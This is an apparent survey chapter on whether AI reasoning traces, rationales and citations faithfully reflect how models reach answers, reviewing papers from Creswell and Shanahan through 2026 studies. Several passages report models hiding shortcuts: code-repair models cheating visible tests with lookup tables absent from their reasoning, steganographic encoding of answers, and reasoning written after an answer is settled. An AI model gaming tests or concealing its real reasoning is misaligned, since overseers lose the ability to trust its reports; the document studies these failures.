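Creswell and Shanahan deliberately leave the question $q$ out of the inference call, because a model given the question can "cheat" by writing whatever sentence would answer it. They saw this in EntailmentWriter, an earlier system that is given the goal and writes a whole proof. Its final inferences often helped to answer the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected.

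After each step, the halter receives the question and the newest inference and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the question can be answered. If the output is "no", the system takes another step. If it is "yes", a second call receives the inference and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option that best matches the inference. If the system reaches its step limit, it returns "Unknown".

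The halter is less restricted on ProofWriter, a collection of artificial logic puzzles in which the system must decide whether a statement is true, because a single call receives both the inference and the question. Creswell and Shanahan accept this because the dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so a model that relied on the question alone would be right only half the time.

The selection model can choose different statements each time it runs, so one question leads to many possible traces. Beam search explores several of them at once. The system generates $P$ possible first steps, rates them with the value function and keeps the best $B$. It then extends each of these in $P$ ways, giving $B \times P$ traces, and again keeps the best $B$. The rating is the log-probability that the value function assigns to the word "correct", given the context, the question and the trace so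 far. To train the value function, Creswell and Shanahan made faulty steps by swapping a needed statement for a random one and letting the inference model draw a conclusion. Search raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 78.3% to 88.1%, and from 38.4% to 63.4% on puzzles that need five steps.

### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan define two properties of a trace. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the original context $C$ or from an earlier inference:

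$$\text{for every } k \text{ and every } p \in s_k: \quad p \in C \ \text{ or } \ p = i_j \text{ for some } j < k$$

A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference $i_k$ also follows logically from its selection $s_k$.

The sentence labels guarantee that the steps are connected, apart from rare cases that probably come from malformed output, but the design only assumes that each step is logically correct. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may write nonsense, and the design can't prevent it. On ProofWriter, the inference model drew the right conclusion from a correct selection at least 99.9% of the time. On EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions with looser wording, 64% of its conclusions passed an automatic check of similarity to the reference, though some of the others may have been correct but worded differently.

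Training a model only on correct steps doesn't ensure correct steps on harder problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on valid traces, using artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. Correct answers nearly always came with valid traces on problems as hard as those in training, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The models wrote each solution in one go with the problem in view, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Creswell and Shanahan's system. But that system's inference model also learned only from correct steps, and it may get worse on harder problems in a similar way.

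Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computation mirrors logical validity. Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, this rules out errors of reasoning. Valid traces can still contain steps that the proof doesn't need. In one of the traces the value function rated highest, the system derives three times in a row that the rabbit needs the rabbit. In another, it derives that the bald eagle sees the cow but never uses this.

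### Tests with missing facts

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether their system's answers depend on the trace by giving it a context from a different EntailmentBank problem. They compared it with two models of the same size that have access to the question when they answer. One writes a proof and then the answer, and the other is EntailmentWriter, which they extended to answer questions. The table also shows how often each system invented a fact when the context contained only the needed facts and when it included distractors. None of these systems used search.

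| System | Accuracy, right context | Accuracy, random context | Problems with invented facts | The same, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and inference, with halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 1% | 0% |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 10% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 3% | 0% |

The random-context comparison favors the restricted system somewhat unfairly, because that system can return "Unknown" and so score well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. EntailmentWriter's 23.0% is no better than guessing, and 30.0% is only slightly better, so the scores are weak evidence that the other two systems answered from memory. The test does show that the restricted system seldom gives a right answer without suitable statements.

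How often a model invents facts depends mainly on the sentence labels. EntailmentWriter is given the question, but it also refers to statements by label, and it invented almost no facts. Hiding the question from the inference step addresses a separate problem, which is conclusions that don't follow from their premises.

A second test, on ProofWriter, removed the facts and left only the rules needed for each proof, so no valid proof was possible. The model that writes a proof and then an answer fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, and EntailmentWriter from 53.5% to 53.4%, so the facts had evidently made little difference to either. The restricted system fell from 78.3% to 29.5% and returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases.

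If those last two percentages refer to the same questions, fewer than 1% of the system's answers were wrong, even though it lacked the facts and should have been wrong on about half the questions it answered. The selection model may have picked a rule whose conclusion matched the question, and the inference model may then have asserted that conclusion without checking the rule's conditions. Such conclusions would usually be true, because the context contained only rules that belong to a real proof. Creswell and Shanahan suspect a similar shortcut in the proof-then-answer model. If their own system did the same, its answers did depend on the trace, but the trace was invalid.

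The restrictions had little effect on accuracy. With search, the system scored 83.2% on EntailmentBank without distractors and 72.9% with them. A model that used the same halter and search but wrote its proofs while seeing the question scored 82.9% and 76.2%. All of these were small models from 2022 that were given the relevant facts. Without distractors, the context contained exactly the facts that support the correct option. In practice, a person or another system has to select those facts before the trace begins.

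### Working backwards from each option

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) lets the model supply its own facts. The system turns each answer option into a hypothesis, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity", and looks for premises that would imply it, a method called backward chaining. One model with 11 billion parameters proposes the premises, rates from 0 to 1 how likely each statement is to be true, and rates whether the premises imply the hypothesis. The system uses these ratings, which the paper calls self-querying, to filter out premises that the model rates as false. In the paper, a proof is "truthful" if the model answers "yes" when asked whether each premise is true, so a "truthful" proof can still contain false premises.

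Every hypothesis $H$ has a direct rating $s_d(H)$ and a proof score $s_r(H)$. The proof score multiplies the scores of the premises $p_i$ by the rating $s_e$ of the inference:

$$s_r(H) = s_e(P \vdash H)\prod_i s(p_i), \qquad s(H) = \max\,[\,s_d(H),\ s_r(H)\,]$$

Suppose the model gives the armour hypothesis a direct rating of 0.60. It is more confident that a suit of armour is made of metal (0.98), that metals conduct electricity (0.97), and that the two together imply the hypothesis (0.96). The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.91, so the system keeps the proof. It then tries to prove each premise the same way, up to three steps deep, and drops any proof that doesn't beat the direct rating. The system chooses the option with the best proof as its answer.

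In its best configuration, Entailer scored 75.2% and 75.4% on two sets of science questions, while direct ratings alone scored 75.2% and 74.1%. The proofs therefore did not reduce accuracy, but they improved it very little. A question with four options took about six minutes. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that returns the answer with the most confident score, whether direct or from a proof. For 16.8% and 14.2% of the questions, that answer was not the one with the best proof. They note that this version loses the guarantee of faithfulness.

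Six annotators compared 100 of Entailer's one-step proofs, all for correct answers, with explanations from Macaw, a question-answering model that writes free-text explanations. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's in 57% of comparisons and Macaw's in 23%. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, these judgements measure plausibility. The claim that Entailer's proofs are faithful is based on its rule for choosing an answer, which doesn't depend on the annotators' judgements.

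The rule also leaves much of the decision unexplained. The system tries to prove every option, including the false ones. An early version generated the argument that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. Each proof is built to support a conclusion that came first, much like a rationale, and the system chooses between the proofs using a neural network's unexplained ratings.

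Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions where the direct rating gave the right answer and the proof led to a wrong one. A third of these errors came from false beliefs, such as that desert plants grow closer together to save water. In another 20%, the proof was nearly a tautology. One premise restated the hypothesis in other words, so the proof added little to the direct rating, although it looked like reasoning.

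### Looking ahead before choosing a step

A step can be perfectly valid and still lead nowhere. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, argue that Entailer and Creswell and Shanahan's system lack foresight, because they pick each step without working out where it leads. Their own system, FAME, has a language model called the controller that chooses between retrieving facts from a fixed collection, combining facts into a conclusion, and stopping. Before it settles on a line of proof, the system tries out different sequences of actions and rates the results. At each state $s$, it tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

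$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ reflects the quality of the states that the action has led to so far, $P$ is the controller's initial preference for it, $N$ counts how often the system has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. An untried action has a small denominator, so the system tries it if the controller's initial preference for it is high enough. As the counts grow, the measured results matter more than the initial preference. On a development set, this planning method answered 67.7% of questions correctly, compared with 64.2% for beam search and 59.1% for always taking the controller's first choice. All three methods were limited to 30 actions.

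On the EntailmentBank test questions, FAME scored 67.1%, and the best earlier method scored 53.1%. With the contexts that Creswell and Shanahan used, it scored 91.5%, or 78.2% with distractors. Three people then checked the proofs for 50 questions. They found that 66.0% of FAME's steps were valid, compared with 48.0% of Entailer's and 38.3% of those by ChatGPT in its version of December 2022. ChatGPT nevertheless answered 92% of questions correctly, so its success can't have depended on writing valid proofs. (Current models may do much better on both counts.)

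Hong and colleagues call a proof "faithful" if its conclusion supports the chosen option. That condition makes the proof sufficient for the answer but not necessary. FAME scores each option by averaging the rating of its proof and the controller's confidence that the hypothesis "is proved". The controller reads the hypothesis throughout, so its confidence may partly reflect how plausible the option seems on its own.

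FAME also rates proofs leniently, because it averages the scores of the steps, while Entailer multiplies them. Three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have an average of 0.65 and a product of about 0.05. A proof with one bad step could therefore still get the highest rating in FAME.

### Training a model to answer from its reasoning

These pipelines need worked proofs for training, and few datasets have them. Ordinary chain of thought doesn't need them, but a model that still has the question as input can answer without using its chain. Puduppully and colleagues produced an extreme case by training models on traces from unrelated problems. The models learned to write about the wrong quantities, and none of their traces passed the check. They still correctly answered 82% of problems at the training difficulty, mainly because they solved nearly all the short ones.

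*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by deleting the question after the model has read it and written a chain of thought. The same model then has to predict the answer from the chain alone. "Markovian" describes a process whose next state depends only on the current one, which here is the text of the chain. The model rereads this text from the beginning, so, unlike in *CASE*, no internal states carry over from when it could see the question. The chain is in ordinary language, unlike the code in Faithful CoT.

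Training rewards chains that make the correct answer more likely:

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{chain}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{chain}')$$

The reward is the log probability of the correct answer under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, given its chain, minus the log probability of that answer under a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi'$, given the copy's own chain. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's writing keeps the chains close to normal text. On sums of fifteen numbers, the untrained model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time and wrote down each subtotal.

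Viteri and colleagues compared the method with a version trained the same way that keeps the question in the model's input. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Before training | Answers from the chain alone | Question stays in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
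| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Removing the question lowers performance by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from zero on ARC-Challenge to 13.2 points on MMLU.

The researchers also damaged the chains by deleting words, replacing characters or cutting off one end. Models that couldn't see the question lost an average of 8.9 points more accuracy than models that could, and 25.0 points more on ARC-Challenge. This is good evidence that the restriction works as intended. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning, because a model that can't see the question is bound to lose accuracy when the only text it has is damaged.

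*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by Jia, Benton and Easley, takes a milder approach and leaves the question in view when the model is in use. Its aim is to make chains more complete, in the sense that the prompt $P$ adds almost no information about the answer $A$ once the chain $C$ is known:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

The model writes its solutions and earns its rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the calculation that updates its weights is different, and the paper tries four versions of it:

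- The update mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt (drawing on it directly) during this calculation.
- The gradient mask lets the answer attend to the prompt but doesn't strengthen that connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions of the chain of thought contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly works less well.

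In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly copied the guess but seldom mentioned it in its reasoning. All four versions made it mention the guess substantially more often, and with CoT Gradient it also solved more of the problems where the guess was wrong. After ordinary training, changing the guess in the prompt affected the answer more than changing it in the chain. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing it in the chain had about as much effect or more.

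In a second experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. Every version learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the reasoning after ordinary training or with the gradient mask, but it appeared much more often in the other three versions. In the paper's printed example, a hurried reader could still miss the table, because the reasoning is about empty inputs and other generic faults, and the table appears inside a program labelled as corrected.

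The last experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a new situation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems without hints and was then given wrong hints. It followed them about as often after training with CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. When it followed a hint after CoT Gradient training, about 90% of its chains of thought referred to the hint at least implicitly. Such references became rarer as ordinary training went on.

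Jia and colleagues conclude that their methods make shortcuts easier to see but do not always remove them. The methods change how a model tends to behave without imposing a bottleneck, so the trained model can still use the prompt directly. Even during training, the update mask does not block the route through internal states that *CASE* also allows.

Some of the paper's evidence comes from new measures, such as how much of the answer's sensitivity is to the prompt and how much is to the chain. The researchers checked these measures on two models, one of which acknowledged the influence of a hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models correctly, but a measure based on how far the answer shifts without the chain reversed their order. Two models are too few to validate any of the measures, so the observed behaviour is stronger evidence than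 the scores.

### Information that the steps don't show

A bottleneck controls where information can flow, but it doesn't make the information readable. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which a selector picks the important parts of an input and a predictor answers from those parts alone. For example, they trained one such system to recognise handwritten digits with a selector that could reveal only a single pixel, and it was right 96% of the time.

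One pixel can't show which digit is in a picture. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in its choice of pixel, for instance one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor had learned the code because the two were trained together. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many parts as there are possible answers, the best strategy under this kind of training never needs to reveal more than one part of the input.

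The selected sentence labels could encode the answer in the same way, since a question with four options needs only four distinguishable selections. This is unlikely in Creswell and Shanahan's system because they trained the selection and inference models separately on worked proofs. They never rewarded the pipeline for correct final answers, so the two models had no opportunity to develop a shared code.

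Separate training doesn't prevent the selection model from biasing the argument toward a particular answer. The model receives the question and the options, so it could pick an option first and then select statements that support it. The inference model would then draw valid conclusions from a one-sided selection. The trace would correctly show how the answer follows from those statements, but not why the system chose them. The value function adds to the problem because it also receives the question, and the explanation omits the traces it rejects.

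Jethani and colleagues give a medical example of a related omission. The result of a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting whether a patient will die. A selector can read the troponin result and reveal only the more useful image, so the result affects every prediction but never appears in an explanation. Similarly, a statement in Creswell and Shanahan's context could affect which other statements the model selects without being selected itself.

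Markovian training is more vulnerable to hidden codes, because the same network both writes and reads the chain and is rewarded for the two together. Viteri and colleagues expect the penalty for unusual text to discourage such codes. They also gave chains from Llama to other models, including GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. As training went on, the chains became more useful to these models too, which suggests that they don't depend on a code that only Llama can read. But the test can't distinguish a chain that reasons its way to the answer from one that simply states it early, since a stated answer would help GPT-2 too.

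The length limit doesn't rule this out either. In an experiment with Wikipedia articles, the chain had 50 tokens and the text to predict had 100, so the model couldn't copy the text into the chain, but an answer to a question is much shorter than the chain and would fit. Viteri and colleagues instead assume that the model can't work out the answer while it reads the question. This is plausible for hard problems but less so for easy ones, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models often settled on an answer before their written steps reached it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could settle on an answer first and write a correct chain afterward. They claim only that the chain is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the computation.

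*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models learn to hide a message in innocent-looking text more easily than they learn to do hidden reasoning. A model that has already worked out the answer only needs to hide a message to get that answer through a bottleneck, and a choice between four options can be encoded in two bits.

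## Rationales written after or alongside the answer

A bottleneck takes effort to build and can reduce accuracy. Many systems instead answer in whatever way works best and produce the explanation separately, either by marking the parts of the input that mattered or by writing a justification.

### Highlighted words

An attribution method scores each word of the input for its influence on the answer, and the words with the highest scores become highlights. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, removes words at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Gradient attribution uses the model's internal calculations instead. In the version that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, settled on, the score of word $i$ is

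$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, l_p \rVert_1$$

Here $l_p$ is the number the model computes for its chosen answer $p$ before turning it into a probability, and $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the word. The gradient measures how a tiny change in each number in $x_i$ affects $l_p$, and the score is the sum of the sizes of these effects.

Both methods work on models that weren't designed to be explained, but a highlight doesn't show what the model did with a word. If "15:30" and "40 minutes" were highlighted in the museum question, the model could have done the arithmetic correctly, done it incorrectly or not done it at all.

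Other models select text first and answer from the selection. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, split a document into sentences and gave each one, together with the question, to the language model BERT. BERT predicts an answer from each sentence separately. The sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the highlight, and its prediction becomes the system's answer. In training, the confidence $c_i$ for each sentence determines how much its error $l_i$ counts:

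$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}, \qquad L = \sum_i w_i\, l_i$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident sentence. The weights always add up to 1, so the model can't reduce its total error $L$ by being unsure about everything. It has to be most confident where its predictions are right, so it learns to pick useful sentences even though nobody has marked them.

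The hidden codes that Jethani and colleagues found are unlikely here because this model makes each prediction without seeing the other sentences, whereas their selector saw the whole image before revealing any pixels. Glockner and colleagues point out that the highlight is faithful only at the level of whole sentences, because the model may have used only part of the highlighted sentence.

On Fever, the system scored 90.1%, and a BERT model that read the whole document scored 90.2%. On film reviews, the system scored only 60.6%, compared with BERT's 90.1%, largely because a review often contains evidence for both verdicts. On MultiRC, the system scored 66.8% using one sentence, close to BERT's 67.7%, even though every question in that dataset needs at least two. One highlighted sentence can't contain the full argument for an answer there, so the system was probably relying on shortcuts.

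### Explanations learned from people

Many answers depend on knowledge that isn't in the input, and highlights can't supply it. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) therefore collected explanations in ordinary language. In its task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

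Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, built a similar collection, CoS-E, for multiple-choice questions. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

In both projects, the annotators saw the correct answer before they wrote anything. Their explanations justify that answer and may not describe how they would have found it themselves, let alone how a model would. A model that imitates these explanations learns to write good justifications, but the data doesn't train it to report on its own processing.

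Developers have used such data in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | The explanation is based on | The answer is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explain | the question and the answer | the question |
| Explain, then answer | the question | the explanation, sometimes with the question |
| Both together | the question, in one model that also answers | the question, in the same model |

Camburu and colleagues compared the first two. When their network answered first, it was right 84.0% of the time, the same as without explanations. They then read its explanations for the first 100 test items and found that only 34.7% were correct among the 80 items it had answered correctly. In the reverse arrangement, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the answer from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but 64.3% of explanations were correct. The order doesn't account for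 all of this improvement. The better explainer also had an attention mechanism, without which the figure was 49.8%, and the researchers had chosen its settings for good explanations rather than accurate answers.

When one network writes an explanation and a second network answers without receiving the question, the second must rely on the explanation. But the explanation can carry an answer that the first network has already chosen. A classifier given only the human explanations in e-SNLI predicted the right label 96.8% of the time. The wording often reveals the label, since "does not imply" nearly always appears in explanations for "neither". Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model that explains first must still implicitly predict the answer, because it needs an answer to justify.

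Rajani and colleagues let the answering model see the question as well as the generated explanation. On development questions, accuracy rose from 63.8% without explanations to 72.6%. The gain suggests the explanations helped, but the model could still ignore any particular one. Accuracy reached 89.8% with human explanations, but that test was unfair because the writers knew the answers. The researchers also trained a model to complete a "because" clause after seeing the question and answer. They called its output rationalization and said it could not count as common-sense reasoning.

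### The link between answer and rationale

In the third arrangement, a single model is trained to produce both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the 220-million-parameter version of Google's T5. A typical output is "have fun explanation: eating a hamburger with friends is fun." T5 writes one token at a time, so it has fixed the answer before it begins the explanation. The explanation therefore can't be causally faithful. It could still have explanatory faithfulness if the model uses the same processing for both.

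Wiegreffe and colleagues preferred this arrangement for the practical reason that even human explanations are often insufficient without the question. On the five-option version of CoS-E, a model that read only the human explanation and the options scored 68.6%, while one that also read the question scored 80.8%. On e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, the gap was only one point. On the same version of CoS-E, explanations from the joint model also pointed to the right answer 53.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for those from a model that explained first.

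They then ran two tests of whether the answer and the rationale are linked inside the model. In one, they added random noise to the numbers representing the input. If the noise ruined the answers but not the rationales, or the reverse, the two would have to depend on largely separate processing. On the three-option version of CoS-E, both stayed good until the noise variance reached about 15. Both failed at about 20, when the model was writing things like "a hamburger is a hamburger".

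For the other test, they used gradient attribution to find the words that mattered most for the answer. When they hid these words and retrained the model, the quality of its rationales fell further than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the rationale likewise made the answers worse. This link between answers and rationales held in both directions on all three datasets.

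Wiegreffe and colleagues present such a link as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose a model answers "no" to any museum question with a closing time before 16:00, and separately works out the bus times to write its rationale. Enough noise would damage both outputs, and so would hiding the closing time. The model would pass both tests even though its rationale describes arithmetic that had no part in the decision. The tests can show that the answer and the rationale have a common cause, but not that the rationale describes that cause correctly.

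### Rationales in the form of steps

A rationale can also look like a decision sequence. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, designed a structured explanation for questions about a passage. One question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. According to the passage, Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the film, and Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel behind it. The explanation has three parts:

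1. It selects the sentence about Miyazaki.
2. It matches "the film howl's moving castle" in the question with "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence.
3. It states the inference that someone who wrote and directed X also wrote X.

A system could work this way, by finding the sentence, matching the names and reading off the answer. The system that Lamm and colleagues built does not. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for the passage, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation, its model is in essence

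$$p(a, e \mid q, c) = p_1(a \mid q, c)\; p_2(e \mid a, q, c)$$

The first factor chooses the answer without using the explanation, and the second produces an explanation for the chosen answer, so editing the matched names in the explanation would not change the answer. The two parts share their representation of the text, and training them together raised answer accuracy from 73.4% to 74.5%. The explanations therefore affected answers only through training. Lamm and colleagues say explicitly that their models produce rationales, and they list faithful explanations as a separate, harder task that did not yet have an agreed measure.

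### Reasoning written from a known answer

Like the structure of a text, its order is a poor guide to whether the reasoning produced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the model may have settled on that answer before writing the reasoning. Researchers look for signs of this in the model's internal state. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, the answer certainly comes first because developers supply it. They often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they ask a model to write reasoning that leads to the known answer. They then train another model on the results, and that model has to reason without seeing the answers.

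Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer $A$ shapes the reasoning $R$. Their simplest measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's words that turn up in the reasoning. It leaves out words that are already in the question $Q$ and gives rare words more weight. Trajectory anchoring compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

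$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \big[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far. A large value means that the answer is steering the writing at each step. Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer becomes to predict once the reasoning is available:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

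Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer. If the reasoning raises it from −2 to −1, the score is 0.5. Sound reasoning should also make the answer predictable, so a high score isn't a fault in itself.

The table gives rescaled scores for reasoning written under four kinds of instruction. On the trajectory and probabilistic anchoring scales, the low end is based on reasoning written without the answer, and the high end on the answer itself pasted in as reasoning. The last column gives the share of traces in the lower half of both scales.

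| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Also, don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to conceal the answer removed a few telltale words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, since a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. This is only an analogy, but the measurements show that reasoning can look more independent of the answer even as it becomes more dependent on it.

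The outline method works better. The model first lists steps by type, such as planning, retrieval or inference, and describes each without giving its result, as in "calculate the ratio". It then expands the outline into full reasoning. The answer remains in the model's context throughout, so the method reduces the answer's influence but doesn't remove it.

The student models also did better with the outlines. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored 33.3% after training on ordinary reverse reasoning, 35.0% when the instructions were to conceal the answer, and 44.2% when a specially trained teacher wrote the reasoning from outlines. The training data contained little mathematics of this kind, so the fall from 70.0% isn't due to rationalization alone. The difference between the methods is more informative, though the 11-point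 gap between ordinary reverse reasoning and the outlines amounts to only about three of AIME's 30 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 49.5% with ordinary reverse reasoning and 56.6% with the outlines.

### Citations added to a finished answer

A source citation can also be a rationale. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that write the answer and its citations in one pass from systems that draft the answer and then add or check citations. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), some systems of the second kind trace sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns, and so draw on the process that produced the answer. Others run a new search for documents that agree with the draft. Wallat and colleagues call citations from such a search unfaithful by design, because the documents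 it finds had no part in producing the answer.

Writing the citations in the same pass as the answer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that supports this. The citation is correct, but it would look the same if the model had produced the answer from its training and then found a matching passage. A citation of a document about Berlin's nightlife would suggest that the model had done this, since that document contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't support the answer.

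Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from sources. They took short phrases from its cited answers, usually two to four tokens long, and added them without context to other documents. When they ran the model again, it cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases for random documents, 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The test assumes that adding a phrase doesn't change where the model gets its answer, which they acknowledge they did not check.

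In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead replaced a value, such as a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the new value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original has used its memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

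The rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The model may follow a passage that seems plausible and fall back on memory when the passage seems implausible, so it is hard to say how often it uses memory with unedited passages.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim could not tell which answers came from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. But in this experiment the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates, so an accurate check should have detected the mismatch. Their argument is stronger for ordinary use, where the passage agrees with the answer and even a perfect check would pass it.

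van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B, using short factual questions. They copied internal states between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one, to see which states switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's state at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the parts responsible for citing restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This suggests that the model can decide to cite separately from working out its answer, at least in one small model on simple questions.

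### Reasons to explain after the fact

Rationales can still be useful, and there is an old argument for separating them from the system's own reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, observed that the explanations of systems like MYCIN were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than its users. They argued that an effective explanation for a user often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. In their approach, the expert system works as before, and a separate process then constructs the explanation. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the idea to manufacturing, with a tool that justifies a production plan without using the record of how the planner found it.

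Clancey's medical students needed this kind of help because MYCIN's trace did not contain the medical reasons for its rules. For a user checking whether the advice is right, those reasons are better evidence than the order in which a program tried its rules.

A rationale can help people check an answer, wherever the rationale came from. Lamm and colleagues showed 354 people questions, passages and proposed answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 67.5% of cases correctly. Those who also saw the matched phrases of a QED explanation judged 70.2% correctly, mostly because they spotted more wrong answers. The researchers had added these explanations by hand, so the explanations could not have faithfully described how the model produced its wrong answers. They probably helped by showing people a questionable step. For example, if a system had named Diana Wynne Jones as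 the writer of the film, a QED explanation would have had to match the film with the novel.

But the benefit was small. The participants knew that about half the answers were wrong but still accepted more than 70% of them. The researchers had also told them, falsely, that the system used the highlighted information to reach its answers. That false claim doesn't matter much for judging a single answer against a passage, but it would mislead someone trying to repair the system.

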